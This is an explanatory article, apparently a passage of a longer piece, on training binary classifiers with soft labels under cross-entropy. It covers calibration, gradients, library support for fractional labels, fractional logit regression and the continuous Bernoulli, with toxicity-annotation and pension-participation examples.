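# Soft-label binary cross-entropy: training classifiers on labels between zero and one, and what it does to calibration

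## What are soft labels, binary cross-entropy and calibration?

A binary classifier is a program that answers a yes/no question about an input, such as whether an email is spam or whether a scan shows a tumour. Most classifiers learn from examples that already have an answer, called a label. By convention, 1 means yes and 0 means no. A hard label is exactly 0 or 1, while a soft label can be any number from 0 to 1. Binary cross-entropy is the usual formula for scoring a classifier's output against the label during training, and it works with both hard and soft labels.

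Suppose ten readers judge whether an online comment is rude, and seven say yes. A developer can label the comment 1, the majority-vote label, or 0.7, the vote fraction (the share of readers who said yes).

In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) trained models on both kinds of label, using 115,737 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. At least ten crowd-workers judged whether each comment contained a personal attack. The paper gives the example of a comment that seven of ten annotators consider an attack. Most comments did not get a unanimous verdict.

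### From a comment to a prediction

A classifier boils the comment down to a single number. Logistic regression, the simplest model that Wulczyn and colleagues tried, keeps a weight for every short string of words or characters and adds up the weights of the strings that occur in the comment. The total is the logit, written z. It can be any real number, and a higher one favours yes. The sigmoid function then squeezes the logit into the range from 0 to 1:

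q = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The result, q, is the prediction. A logit of 0 gives 0.5, a logit of 0.85 gives 0.7, and logits of 2.2 and −2.2 give 0.9 and 0.1. A large neural network computes z in a more complicated way, but the last step is the same. A website that needs a plain yes or no compares q with a threshold, often 0.5. Accuracy is the share of cases in which that answer is right.

### The loss

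Training adjusts the weights to make a loss, a number that measures how badly the predictions fit the labels, as small as possible on average. For a hard label, binary cross-entropy is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer: −log q when the label is 1, and −log(1 − q) when it is 0. One formula covers both cases, with y for the label:

loss = −y log q − (1 − y) log(1 − q)

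A hard label makes one of the two cross-entropy terms zero, but the formula also works for labels between 0 and 1. With y = 0.7, both terms remain and the loss is −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q), a weighted average of the two hard-label penalties.

| Prediction q | Loss if y = 1 | Loss if y = 0.7 | Loss if y = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 1.64 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 0.61 | 1.20 |
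| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.76 | 2.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.39 | 4.61 |

When the label is 1, the loss keeps falling as the prediction approaches 1. When the label is 0.7, the loss is lowest at a prediction of 0.7, and a prediction of 0.99 gives more than twice that loss.

Soft labels need no special software. In PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, labels for the *BCELoss* function only need to be "numbers between 0 and 1", according to its documentation. The function also stops the logarithm from going below −100, so a prediction of exactly 0 or 1 cannot produce an infinite loss. PyTorch's *BCEWithLogitsLoss* takes the logit and applies the sigmoid itself, which reduces numerical error.

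### Calibration

A single day's weather cannot show whether a 70% forecast of rain was right, but a record of many days can. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, explains the difference between predictions of 0.6 and 0.9 by counting. About 60 of every 100 events predicted at 0.6 should occur, and about 90 of every 100 predicted at 0.9. Predictions are calibrated if they pass this test at every value. The table shows an invented forecaster's record over 40 days.

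| Forecast chance of rain | Days with this forecast | Days with rain | Share with rain | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | 2 | 0.2 | calibrated |
| 0.4 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | underconfident |
| 0.7 | 10 | 7 | 0.7 | calibrated |
| 0.9 | 10 | 6 | 0.6 | overconfident |

Overconfident predictions are too close to 0 or 1 for the quantity they are meant to predict, and underconfident ones are too close to 0.5. A forecaster can be overconfident at some values and underconfident at others, as in the table. Many papers describe this using confidence, the probability that a model gives to its most likely answer. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, calls a model overconfident where its confidence exceeds its accuracy. The two usages agree on the table. For example, a 0.4 forecast of rain means 0.6 confidence in a dry day, but nine of those ten days were dry, so the forecast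 is underconfident in both senses.

With soft labels, calibration compares predictions with the average label instead of the share of ones. If a model gives 0.7 to a large group of comments, and on average 70% of readers call those comments rude, the model is calibrated at 0.7. A calibrated model can still be wrong on individual comments. If two comments have vote fractions of 0.5 and 0.9, a model that outputs 0.7 for both matches their average but is off by 0.2 on each. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, describes a stricter standard, human-uncertainty calibration, which requires the prediction to match the annotators' split on every item.

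Calibration matters because people use predicted probabilities to make decisions. Höltgen gives the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying one on a dry day causes 1 unit of annoyance, and getting caught in the rain without one causes 3. If the chance of rain is p, the expected annoyance is 1 − p with the umbrella and 3p without it, so carrying it is better whenever p is above 0.25. Someone who minds the rain less will choose a higher threshold. Calibrated forecasts are useful to both people. Höltgen proves that if forecasts are calibrated over a set of days, a threshold of 0.25 gives the first person the least total annoyance of any threshold over those days.

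### Calibrated but useless, accurate but miscalibrated

A model can be calibrated and still be useless. In the Wikipedia data, a majority of annotators saw an attack in 11.7% of the comments. A program that ignores the text and outputs 0.117 every time is perfectly calibrated against the majority-vote labels, because all the comments share one prediction and 11.7% of them have the label 1. With a threshold of 0.5, it classifies every comment as a non-attack and is right 88.3% of the time. But it can't help a moderator find attacks, because it gives every comment the same score.

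Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, notes that the base rate (the overall share of yes cases) and the true probability for each input are both calibrated predictors, but only the true probability is informative. On a finite sample, the base rate can look better calibrated than the true probability. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) gives examples in which a constant prediction gets a lower measured calibration error than reporting the true probabilities.

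A program can also have the opposite fault, perfect accuracy with poor calibration. Suppose it outputs 0.6 for every attack and 0.4 for every harmless comment. Its accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 is 100%, but it is badly underconfident, since all the comments at 0.6 are attacks and none of those at 0.4 are. Both faults raise binary cross-entropy. With the Wikipedia proportions, the average loss is 0.36 for the constant program and 0.51 for the 0.6/0.4 program, so the constant program scores better even though it cannot separate attacks from harmless comments. A third program that outputs 0.95 for attacks and 0.05 for harmless comments has a much lower loss than either, at 0.05.

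A loss is proper if its expected value is lowest when the prediction equals the true probability. Binary cross-entropy is proper. Suppose that a randomly chosen reader has a 0.7 chance of calling the comment rude, and that the label is one such reader's answer, 0 or 1. For a prediction q, the expected binary cross-entropy is 0.7 × (−log q) + 0.3 × (−log(1 − q)). The y = 0.7 column of the loss table lists these values, and the lowest is at q = 0.7. The absolute difference between label and prediction is not a proper loss. Its expected value is 0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q = 0.7 − 0.4q, which is lowest at q = 1, so a model trained on it would do best by predicting 1 instead of 0.7. Valdenegro-Toro notes that accuracy is not proper either. In this example, every prediction above 0.5 gets the same score.

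### Where soft labels come from

The vote fraction is only one route to a label such as 0.7.

- Annotators' votes. The usual method divides the yes votes by the number of annotators. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) also describes an alternative that feeds the vote counts through an exponential formula, the softmax, so that an answer with no votes still gets some probability. The choice matters a great deal: on raw counts of seven and three, the softmax gives 0.98 instead of 0.7. The number of voters varies as well. CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs, has about 51 annotators per image, according to *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026). The cyberbullying comments in *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) have five labels each, and that paper points out that five labels are only a sample: even a model that knew how the whole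 pool of annotators would split could not match them exactly.
- Stated probabilities. One annotator can say "I am 70% sure that this is rude". Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, cite a dataset of this kind, CIFAR-10S, whose makers asked every annotator for a soft label of their own.
- Repeated trials. If a gardener sows ten seeds from one batch and seven germinate, the batch gets the label 0.7. Here the fraction counts events, and nobody's judgement comes into it.
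- Another model's outputs. In knowledge distillation, developers train a model, the student, on the predictions of an existing model, the teacher.
- Formulas. Label smoothing moves every hard label a fixed distance towards the middle. At a typical setting, a 1 becomes 0.95 and a 0 becomes 0.05 in a yes/no task. Mixup blends pairs of training examples together with their labels, so a blend of 70% of a rude example and 30% of a harmless one has the label 0.7.
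- Ratings. If readers score rudeness from 1 to 5 and the average is 3.8, rescaling to the range from 0 to 1 gives (3.8 − 1) / 4 = 0.7.

The loss formula makes no distinction between these. A rating of 3.8 and a seven-to-three vote enter it as the same number.

### What people would say and what is the case

When labels come from votes, a model's predictions can be calibrated to more than one quantity. Wulczyn and colleagues note that a model trained on vote fractions predicts the share of annotators who would call a comment an attack, while a model trained on majority-vote labels predicts the probability that most of them would. If 70% of a large pool of readers find a comment rude and a website asks ten of them at random, at least six will call it rude about 85% of the time. So 0.7 and 0.85 can both be correct predictions for the same comment, depending on which quantity the model was trained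 to predict.

Tao and colleagues built an artificial example in which improving calibration against the annotators' majority vote worsened calibration against their actual split. Annotators split 70 to 30 on one cluster of data points and agreed on the rest. The researchers trained a small network on majority-vote labels, then used majority-vote labels again to rescale its logits, a standard way to improve calibration. Rescaling reduced the average gap between prediction and observed frequency from 3.25% to 1.11% when measured against the majority vote, but increased it from 6.26% to 9.64% when measured against the actual split.

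All of this concerns people's opinions, which may be all there is to predict for a quality like rudeness. At least one public service, Perspective API, defined its scores as predictions of opinion. It rates online comments for toxicity and will remain active until December 31, 2026. According to its documentation, as quoted by a GitHub user, a score of 0.8 means that "8 out of 10 people would perceive that comment as toxic".

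A skin lesion is different because a laboratory can examine the tissue. Suppose dermatologists tend to err on the side of caution to avoid missing a cancer, so that of the lesions that 70% of them call malignant, only 40% are. A model that outputs 0.7 for those lesions is perfectly calibrated to dermatologists' opinions, but it overestimates the probability of cancer by 0.3. The term "true label" can obscure this difference. Tao and colleagues use it for the answer of a randomly chosen expert, so their "true-label calibration" is calibration to expert opinion, even in their experiments on skin lesions.

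Researchers disagree about how to treat annotators' votes. The Dawid–Skene method, an old and common way of combining them, assumes that a true label exists and estimates it from the votes, treating disagreement as error. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues instead that, on data with genuine uncertainty, the distribution of votes "is the ground truth, not a noisy signal to be resolved". That position is reasonable for rudeness but not for the lesion, where the votes are evidence about something a biopsy can settle. Only a comparison with biopsy results can show whether a prediction of 0.7 means a 70% chance of cancer.

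## What does the loss do with a label between zero and one?

We can work out how a soft label affects a model by applying a little calculus to the loss formula, −y log q − (1 − y) log(1 − q).

### Why the loss does not reach zero

For a label of 0.7, the best prediction is 0.7, but the loss there is still 0.611. The reason becomes visible when the loss is split into two parts:

loss = [−y log y − (1 − y) log(1 − y)] + [y log(y/q) + (1 − y) log((1 − y)/(1 − q))]

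The first bracket is the entropy of the label. It measures how uncertain a yes/no outcome is when yes has probability y. Entropy is zero for a hard label (0 log 0 counts as 0) and highest, at 0.693, for a label of 0.5. The second bracket is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the prediction is from the label.

The KL divergence is zero when q = y and positive everywhere else. The proof uses the fact that log t is never more than t − 1, and equals it only at t = 1. With q/y and (1 − q)/(1 − y) in place of t, minus the divergence is at most

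y(q/y − 1) + (1 − y)((1 − q)/(1 − y) − 1) = (q − y) + (y − q) = 0

So the divergence itself can't be negative, and the whole loss is lowest at q = y. For the rude comment, the two parts look like this:

| Prediction q | Entropy of the label 0.7 | KL divergence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.611 | 0.082 | 0.693 |
| 0.7 | 0.611 | 0 | 0.611 |
| 0.9 | 0.611 | 0.154 | 0.765 |
| 0.99 | 0.611 | 0.778 | 1.389 |

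For a label of 0.7, predictions of 0.5 and 0.9 are equally far off, but the divergence is almost twice as large for 0.9. The same error also produces a larger divergence when the label is near 0 or 1. Predicting 0.45 for a label of 0.5 gives a divergence of 0.005, while predicting 0.90 for a label of 0.95 gives 0.017.

The entropy term confuses people who expect a perfect prediction to have a loss of zero. In the PyTorch forum thread *Cross entropy for soft label*, a commenter points out that the loss is almost 0.7 when label and prediction are both 0.5, and suggests that the asymmetry of the loss could explain another user's poor results. The entropy term, at least, can't cause poor training, because training changes q and the entropy doesn't depend on q.

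Soft labels make the raw loss harder to interpret. If every label is 0.7, a model with an average loss of 0.62 is almost perfect. With hard labels, 0.62 is only slightly better than the 0.693 that a model gets by predicting 0.5 every time. Subtracting the average entropy of the labels leaves the average KL divergence, which is zero for a perfect fit on any dataset.

### How the label moves the logit

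A model changes its prediction by changing the logit, z. Since q = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), the two penalties become −log q = log(1 + e^(−z)) and −log(1 − q) = z + log(1 + e^(−z)). Putting them into the loss gives

loss = (1 − y)z + log(1 + e^(−z))

The documentation for *tf.nn.sigmoid_cross_entropy_with_logits*, a function in Google's TensorFlow machine learning library, follows the same steps, then adds one more because e^(−z) becomes too large for 32-bit arithmetic when the logit z falls below about −89. The function therefore computes max(z, 0) − yz + log(1 + e^(−|z|)), which has the same value but never raises e to a positive power.

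The gradient is the slope of the loss, and training moves the logit in the downhill direction. Differentiating the loss with respect to z gives

gradient = (1 − y) − e^(−z)/(1 + e^(−z)) = (1 − y) − (1 − q) = q − y

The gradient of the loss with respect to the logit z is the prediction q minus the label. If the prediction is too low, training raises the logit, and if it is too high, training lowers it. With a label of 0.7, the gradient is zero at z = log(0.7/0.3) = 0.847. The loss has no other minimum in z where training could get stuck, because the slope of the gradient, q(1 − q), is always positive.

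A hard label has no such balance point. With y = 1, the gradient is q − 1, which is negative for every finite logit, so a higher logit always lowers the loss. Suppose training starts a single logit at 0 and subtracts the full gradient at each step. With a label of 1, the logit is 2.3 after 10 steps, 4.6 after 100 and 6.9 after 1,000, and it keeps growing. With a label of 0.7, the logit is 0.78 after 10 steps and settles at 0.847 well before step 100.

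A real model applies the same weights to every comment, so training on one comment also affects the logits of others. A comment labelled 1 may have a moderate logit because similar comments labelled 0 lower it. Developers can also keep logits moderate by stopping training early or adding a penalty on large weights (regularisation). scikit-learn's *LogisticRegression*, a widely used Python implementation, applies regularisation by default.

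The same gradient shows what logistic regression learns from each word. Suppose the model adds a weight to the logit whenever a comment contains "idiot". Each such comment contributes q − y to the gradient for that weight. Without regularisation, these contributions add up to zero at the lowest loss, so the average prediction for training comments containing "idiot" equals their average label. This holds for both hard and soft labels, but it is weaker than calibration, which requires comments with the same prediction to have an average label equal to that prediction.

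### One soft label equals several hard ones

The loss is linear in y, which means that the loss for a soft label is a weighted average of the losses for the two hard labels:

loss(y, q) = y × loss(1, q) + (1 − y) × loss(0, q)

A developer can therefore replace a comment labelled 0.7 with two copies, one labelled 1 with a weight of 0.7 and one labelled 0 with a weight of 0.3. At a prediction of 0.9, the copies' total loss is 0.7 × 0.105 + 0.3 × 2.303 = 0.765, the same as the soft label's. The two losses are equal at every prediction, so their gradients are equal too.

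If an example gets seven votes for 1 and three for 0, the average loss over the ten votes equals the loss for the single label 0.7. In general, averaging the votes and then computing the loss gives the same result as computing the loss for each vote and then averaging.

A soft label made by averaging votes records the fraction of yes votes but not the number of votes. A comment with seven yes votes out of ten gets the same label, 0.7, as one with 70 out of 100. The two comments then count equally in the total loss, whereas adding up the losses for individual votes would give the second comment ten times the weight of the first. Multiplying each soft label's loss by its number of votes restores that weighting.

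With other losses, averaging the votes beforehand can change what the model learns. For example, if the loss is the absolute difference between prediction and label, the best prediction is 1 for the ten separate votes but 0.7 for the single label 0.7.

### Many examples and the conditional mean

Suppose two comments look identical to a model, but one is labeled 0.5 and the other 0.9. The model has to give them the same prediction. Because the loss is linear in the label y, their average loss equals the loss for a label of 0.7, so the best shared prediction is 0.7.

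By the same argument, the best prediction for any number of examples with the same input x is their average label. Statisticians call this the conditional mean, written E[y | x], the expected label given the input. It is calibrated because if a group of inputs all have a conditional mean of 0.7, the average label in the group is also 0.7. If the loss were the absolute difference, the best prediction would be the median instead. For three indistinguishable comments labelled 0.2, 0.3 and 1, a prediction of 0.3 minimizes the absolute difference, while the mean, 0.5, minimizes cross-entropy.

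In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) state that the conditional mean minimises cross-entropy over all possible predictors. They work with labels of 0 and 1, but the result also holds for fractional labels because cross-entropy is linear in the label. They also warn that the result may not hold when the choice of predictors is limited, as it is for a real model, which can compute only certain functions of its input. The best of those functions may be neither equal to the conditional mean nor calibrated.

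Even a model that finds the conditional mean learns only an average. For example, a model might see only the length of each comment on two websites. On the first site, 70% of readers find each comment rude. On the second, readers always agree, and they find 70% of the comments of each length rude. On both sites, the best prediction is 0.7 for every comment, and the lowest average loss is 0.611.

The two sites differ in how the loss splits between label entropy and KL divergence. On the first site, all of the 0.611 is label entropy, so no model could get a lower loss. On the second, the labels have no entropy, so all of the loss is KL divergence, which a model that could read the comments might reduce to almost zero.

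### Drawing a hard label at random

A model can also learn from vote fractions without receiving soft labels. *Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) studies stochastic label sampling, which draws a new hard label for every example at the start of each epoch (one pass through the training data). The rude comment gets a 1 with probability 0.7 and a 0 otherwise.

Gheibi and Ghazizadeh prove that the expected loss and the expected gradient are the same as with the soft label. For a yes/no task, the gradient takes one line:

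0.7 × (q − 1) + 0.3 × q = q − 0.7

A label drawn as 0 or 1 gives a noisier gradient than the soft label does. When the soft label and the prediction are both 0.7, the soft label gives a gradient of zero, while a drawn label gives −0.3 if it is a 1 and +0.7 if it is a 0. The gradients from drawn labels average to zero, but their variance is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. In general, drawing labels adds a variance of y(1 − y), where y is the soft label, whatever the prediction. This extra variance is zero when the readers agree and highest, at 0.25, when they split evenly, so most of the noise comes from disputed comments.

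Training software usually averages the gradient over a batch of examples, which reduces the noise. For a batch of 128 comments that all have a vote fraction of 0.7, random labels give the average gradient of the intercept, a constant that the model adds to every logit, a standard deviation of √(0.21/128), or about 0.04.

If the separate votes are available, the software can shuffle each comment's votes once and use one per epoch, starting again when they run out. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh call this multipass. Over ten epochs, the rude comment gets exactly seven 1s and three 0s, whereas ten independent draws could easily produce five 1s or nine.

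The equivalence holds only if the software draws a new label each time it trains on the comment. If it draws a label once and keeps it, the comment has a hard label, and its logit can again grow without limit. In Gheibi and Ghazizadeh's experiments, results got steadily worse the longer each drawn label stayed in use.

Training steps can also differ when the expected gradients are equal. Adam, a popular method for updating weights, divides each step by a running estimate of the gradient's size. Random labels increase that estimate, so Adam takes smaller steps than it would with soft labels.

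### Comparison with squared error

Squared error, (q − y)², is the most familiar alternative to cross-entropy. It is also a proper loss, and its minimiser is also the conditional mean. Weighted copies work for it as well, apart from a constant:

y(q − 1)² + (1 − y)q² = (q − y)² + y(1 − y)

The last term does not depend on the prediction, so it does not affect the gradient. The same predictions therefore minimize both squared error and cross-entropy, but training on squared error can be much slower to correct a bad prediction.

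The difference comes from the sigmoid, whose slope is q(1 − q). The gradient with respect to the logit is this slope times the derivative of the loss with respect to q. For cross-entropy, that derivative is (q − y)/(q(1 − q)), so the slope cancels and leaves q − y. For squared error, the derivative is 2(q − y), so the gradient is 2(q − y)q(1 − q). The factor q(1 − q) shrinks towards zero as the prediction approaches 0 or 1, even if the prediction is badly wrong.

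| Prediction q, for a label of 0.7 | Logit | Gradient of cross-entropy | Gradient of squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.200 | −0.100 |
| 0.1 | −2.2 | −0.600 | −0.108 |
| 0.01 | −4.6 | −0.690 | −0.014 |
| 0.001 | −6.9 | −0.699 | −0.001 |

A prediction of 0.01 is much further from the label than a prediction of 0.5. The cross-entropy gradient is more than three times as large at 0.01 as at 0.5, but the squared-error gradient is only about a seventh as large. A model that starts out confidently wrong may therefore hardly improve under squared error.

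A weak gradient can be an advantage when the label is wrong. Suppose an annotator accidentally labels a harmless comment 1. If the model predicts 0.01, the gradient of cross-entropy is −0.99, and that of squared error is only −0.02. The mistake therefore has little effect on a model trained with squared error, while cross-entropy keeps pushing the model to fit it. The mistake matters less with ten votes per comment, because one wrong vote changes the vote fraction by only 0.1.

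### Which libraries accept fractional labels?

The formula works unchanged for fractional labels. Statisticians also use it for fractions that aren't probabilities, and call it quasi-likelihood. Some software functions accept any label from 0 to 1, but others round it or stop with an error.

- PyTorch's two binary functions accept fractions. So does PyTorch's *CrossEntropyLoss*, which handles two or more classes and takes a probability for each, such as 0.3 for "not rude" and 0.7 for "rude". It does not check that the numbers are valid. In one example in the documentation, the "probabilities" include negative numbers and don't add up to 1, but the function returns a loss of 4.64 without an error message.
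- TensorFlow's function for logits "works for soft binary labels", according to TensorFlow. The documentation for TensorFlow's *tf.keras.losses.BinaryCrossentropy* gives the label as "either 0 or 1". However, that function has a setting for label smoothing, which replaces hard labels with fractions.
- Optax, a library for the JAX framework, accepts labels of 0 and 1 or a set of class probabilities. Users who supply a probability for each class must also supply a logit for each class. The documentation advises particular care with broadcasting, the automatic reshaping of arrays whose sizes don't match.
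- LightGBM, which builds models out of decision trees, has two settings. *binary* requires labels of exactly 0 or 1, and *cross_entropy* accepts anything in between as well.
- CatBoost, another decision-tree library, has two losses with almost the same formula. In CatBoost's *Classification*, a page of its documentation, *CrossEntropy* uses the label as it stands and *Logloss* uses a class of 0 or 1. CatBoost's *Variables used in formulas* defines that class: a label above a chosen border becomes 1, and any other label becomes 0. With a border of 0.5, a seven-to-three vote becomes 1 and a five-to-five vote becomes 0.
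- scikit-learn's classifiers reject fractions. The source code, of which GitVerse hosts a copy, includes a check that raises an "Unknown label type" error for continuous labels.

Weighted copies get around this restriction. In 2017, a user on scikit-learn's mailing list wanted to predict the share of service points that a tennis player wins. Andreas Mueller replied that the use was legitimate but the library had no interface for such labels. Violante (2017), in *Can fit a model with a target array of probabilities?*, suggested entering each case as two rows, one with the label 1 weighted by the number of points won and one with the label 0 weighted by the number of points lost. For the rude comment, the weights would be 7 and 3, or 0.7 and 0.3 to give every comment equal influence. *LogisticRegression* accepts these weights through the *sample_weight* argument of its *fit* method.

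CatBoost uses the same method internally to compute AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks yes cases above no cases. According to CatBoost, the classic version of AUC replaces an example labeled 0.7 with two examples, a 1 with 70% of the original weight and a 0 with 30%.

Violante warns that the copies make cross-validation "a pain". Cross-validation repeatedly splits the data into a training part and a test part, and a random split can put one copy of a comment in each, so that the model is tested on a comment it has already seen in training. scikit-learn's *Glossary of Common Terms and API Elements* describes a remedy, the *groups* setting, which keeps related rows on the same side of the split.

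The size of the weights also matters if the model uses regularisation. Weights of 7 and 3 make the data count ten times as much relative to the penalty as weights of 0.7 and 0.3, so the fitted model can differ. Scikit-learn's developers acknowledge that, as of version 1.8, some of its models don't correctly treat a weight of 7 as seven copies of an example. In models that involve randomness, the two are equivalent only on average.

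Other weights change the target itself. PyTorch's *BCEWithLogitsLoss* has a setting called *pos_weight*, which multiplies the −y log q term. It is meant for datasets in which one answer is rare: for 100 yes cases and 300 no cases, PyTorch recommends a value of 3. With a *pos_weight* of w, the loss is lowest at

q = wy/(wy + 1 − y)

For a label of 0.7 and a positive-class weight of 3, the loss is lowest at a prediction of 2.1/2.4 = 0.875. A model trained with this weight should predict 0.875 for a comment that 70% of readers find rude. Dividing the predicted odds, q/(1 − q), by 3 recovers the original odds. A prediction of 0.875 has odds of 7 to 1, and a third of that is 7 to 3, or a fraction of 0.7.

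## Does it matter whether the label is a probability, a proportion or a rating?

The binary cross-entropy calculation is the same whether the label is a chance of rain, a pension participation rate or a severity score. In each case, training moves the prediction towards the average label, so the prediction has the same meaning as the label.

| Label of 0.7 | Meaning of a calibrated prediction of 0.7 |
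|---|---|
| A 70% chance of rain | It rains on 70 of every 100 such days |
| 70% of a firm's employees have joined its pension plan | Such firms have an average participation rate of 70% |
| Readers rate a comment's rudeness at 3.8 on a scale from 1 to 5 | Such comments have an average rating of 3.8 |

A firm's participation rate is also a probability: if the rate is 0.7, a randomly chosen employee has a 0.7 chance of being a member. But when firms differ in size, the average of their rates can differ from the share of all their employees who are members. Suppose a firm with 100 employees has a participation rate of 0.9 and a firm with 900 has a rate of 0.5. If both firms have the same input features, the model minimizes its unweighted loss by predicting 0.7, the average of the two rates, but only 540 of the 1,000 employees are members. Weighting each firm's loss by its number of employees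 would change the best prediction to 0.54.

A severity rating of 0.7 isn't a probability, because it doesn't mean that some event happens 70% of the time. So we can't compare it with how bad each of the two mistakes would be, the way the umbrella example does.

### Ratings as labels

Labels for online comments can be proportions or ratings. *Which one is more toxic?* (2022) describes a dataset of about 2 million comments, each labeled with the fraction of raters who found it toxic. *CARE* (2026) includes instructions for a language model to score comments from 0 to 9, where 6 stands for "Clearly toxic with direct insults or slurs". Dividing by 9 turns that 6 into 0.67. In the first dataset, 0.67 means that a third of the raters did not find the comment toxic. A developer could merge the two datasets and train on them without getting an error message, but the predictions would have no clear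 meaning.

The numbers behind a rating are also partly arbitrary. The raters in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) chose between "very toxic", "toxic", "unsure" and "not toxic", which the researchers coded as −2, −1, 0 and 1. Rescaled so that "very toxic" is 1 and "not toxic" is 0, "toxic" becomes 0.67 and "unsure" 0.33. Someone else might reasonably put "unsure" at 0.5 and "toxic" at 0.75. That choice can reverse the order of two comments:

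| Answers from ten readers | Average with unsure = 0.33, toxic = 0.67 | Average with unsure = 0.5, toxic = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten "unsure" | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Six "toxic", four "not toxic" | 0.40 | 0.45 |

How several raters' scores are combined also matters. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) compares the highest of each comment's five ratings with their median. The highest ratings were spread fairly evenly over the scale, often because of one outlier, while 53% of comments had a median of "Not at all toxic". A classifier trained with cross-entropy on the five separate ratings would fit their mean rather than the highest rating or the median.

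### Fractional logit

Economists have a long-standing justification for using cross-entropy on proportions. It starts from the Bernoulli distribution, which describes a yes/no outcome where yes has probability q. The probability of a label y is then q^y × (1 − q)^(1−y), and minus its logarithm is binary cross-entropy. Minimising the loss on hard labels therefore means choosing the predictions that make the observed labels most probable, which statisticians call maximum likelihood. This reasoning doesn't apply to a participation rate of 0.7, because a Bernoulli outcome can only be 0 or 1.

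Papke and Wooldridge (1996), in *Econometric Methods for Fractional Response Variables*, used a 1984 theorem by Gouriéroux, Monfort and Trognon to show that the method still works. If the average label for each set of features is the sigmoid of a weighted sum of those features, the estimated weights converge to the true ones as the dataset grows, however the labels are distributed around their average. This happens because the gradient depends on the label only through q − y, the difference between the prediction and the label, which averages zero at the true weights. Economists call this quasi-likelihood method fractional logit.

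The standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of the estimated weights, do depend on the distribution. Ordinary logistic regression software assumes that labels vary as much as Bernoulli outcomes, with variance q(1 − q). Fractions with the same mean vary less, unless they are all 0 or 1. In the simplest model, which makes one prediction q for all cases, the correct standard error is the ordinary one multiplied by

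s / √(q(1 − q))

where s is the standard deviation of the labels. In Papke and Wooldridge's main sample, the mean is 0.848 and the standard deviation 0.170, so the factor is 0.47 and the ordinary standard error is about twice as large as it should be. Papke and Wooldridge recommend robust standard errors, which use the actual gaps between labels and predictions instead of an assumed variance. Developers who only want predictions can ignore the issue.

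Standard errors can also be too small when the cases depend on each other. Linden (2026), in *Beta Regression with Autoregressive Errors for Interrupted Time Series Analysis*, simulated proportions measured repeatedly over time, such as a hospital's readmission rate. Fractional logit estimated the effects of an intervention with almost no bias. But when the series was short and successive measurements were strongly correlated, its tests gave false positives in more than 60% of simulations with no effect, even with standard errors designed for correlated data.

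#### The pension plans

Papke and Wooldridge applied the method to 401(k) plans, American workplace pensions in which the employer may add money to the employee's contributions. The label was the share of eligible employees with an account. The features were the match rate (the employer's contribution per dollar from employees), the firm's size, the plan's age and whether the firm offered another pension. The main analysis covered about 3,800 plans from 1987 with match rates of at most 1.

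More than 40% of these plans had a participation rate of exactly 1. The log-odds of a label y, log(y/(1 − y)), are infinite when y is 1, so the researchers would have had to alter those labels to use a common alternative, fitting a straight line to the log-odds. Even without any 1s, averaging log-odds does not recover the average label. The labels 0.5 and 0.99 have a mean of 0.745, but their average log-odds correspond to a label of 0.91.

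In a straight line fitted to the participation rate itself, 10 cents more per dollar raised participation by 1.6 percentage points at every match rate. With fractional logit, the effect shrank as the match rate rose. For a typical firm, 10 cents added about 2.9 points at a match rate of zero and 1.2 points at a match rate of 1. Fractional logit explained only slightly more of the variation (15.2% against 14.3%), but it passed a test of whether the curve had the right shape, which the straight line clearly failed.

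But the condition about the average label is a real restriction. A further test showed that even the fractional logit model missed some effects that varied with firm size. On the full sample of 4,734 plans, which included match rates up to 5, the model failed the curve test until Papke and Wooldridge added the square of the match rate.

### The missing constant

Loaiza-Ganem and Cunningham (2019), in *The continuous Bernoulli*, object to using the same formula as a probability model for fractions. They studied variational autoencoders, neural networks that compress images into short codes and generate new images from them. Many developers train these networks on MNIST, a collection of greyscale handwritten digits, using binary cross-entropy for each pixel, with the pixel's brightness, from 0 to 1, as the label.

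A variational autoencoder needs a probability distribution over the possible brightness values. For a continuous quantity, that is a density: a curve whose total area is 1. The Bernoulli formula doesn't have this property. With a parameter λ of 0.7, the curve 0.7^y × 0.3^(1−y) rises from 0.3 at y = 0 to 0.7 at y = 1, and the area under it is only 0.47. Loaiza-Ganem and Cunningham multiply the formula by the constant that brings the area to 1:

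C(λ) = log(λ/(1 − λ)) / (2λ − 1), or 2 when λ = 0.5

They call the resulting distribution the continuous Bernoulli. Its mean is not λ but

μ(λ) = λ/(2λ − 1) − 1/log(λ/(1 − λ)), or 0.5 when λ = 0.5

| Parameter λ | Constant C(λ) | Mean μ(λ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 2.12 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 2.75 | 0.67 |
| 0.99 | 4.69 | 0.79 |
| 0.999 | 6.92 | 0.86 |

The corrected loss is binary cross-entropy minus log C(λ). The correction grows without limit as λ approaches 0 or 1, so omitting it matters for MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or white.

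On MNIST, the corrected loss produced sharper digits and raised the model's score by about 300 nats. The score is a lower bound on the log-probability that the model gives to the images, measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. Loaiza-Ganem and Cunningham included the constant when scoring both models, so the difference came from training.

#### Why both results hold

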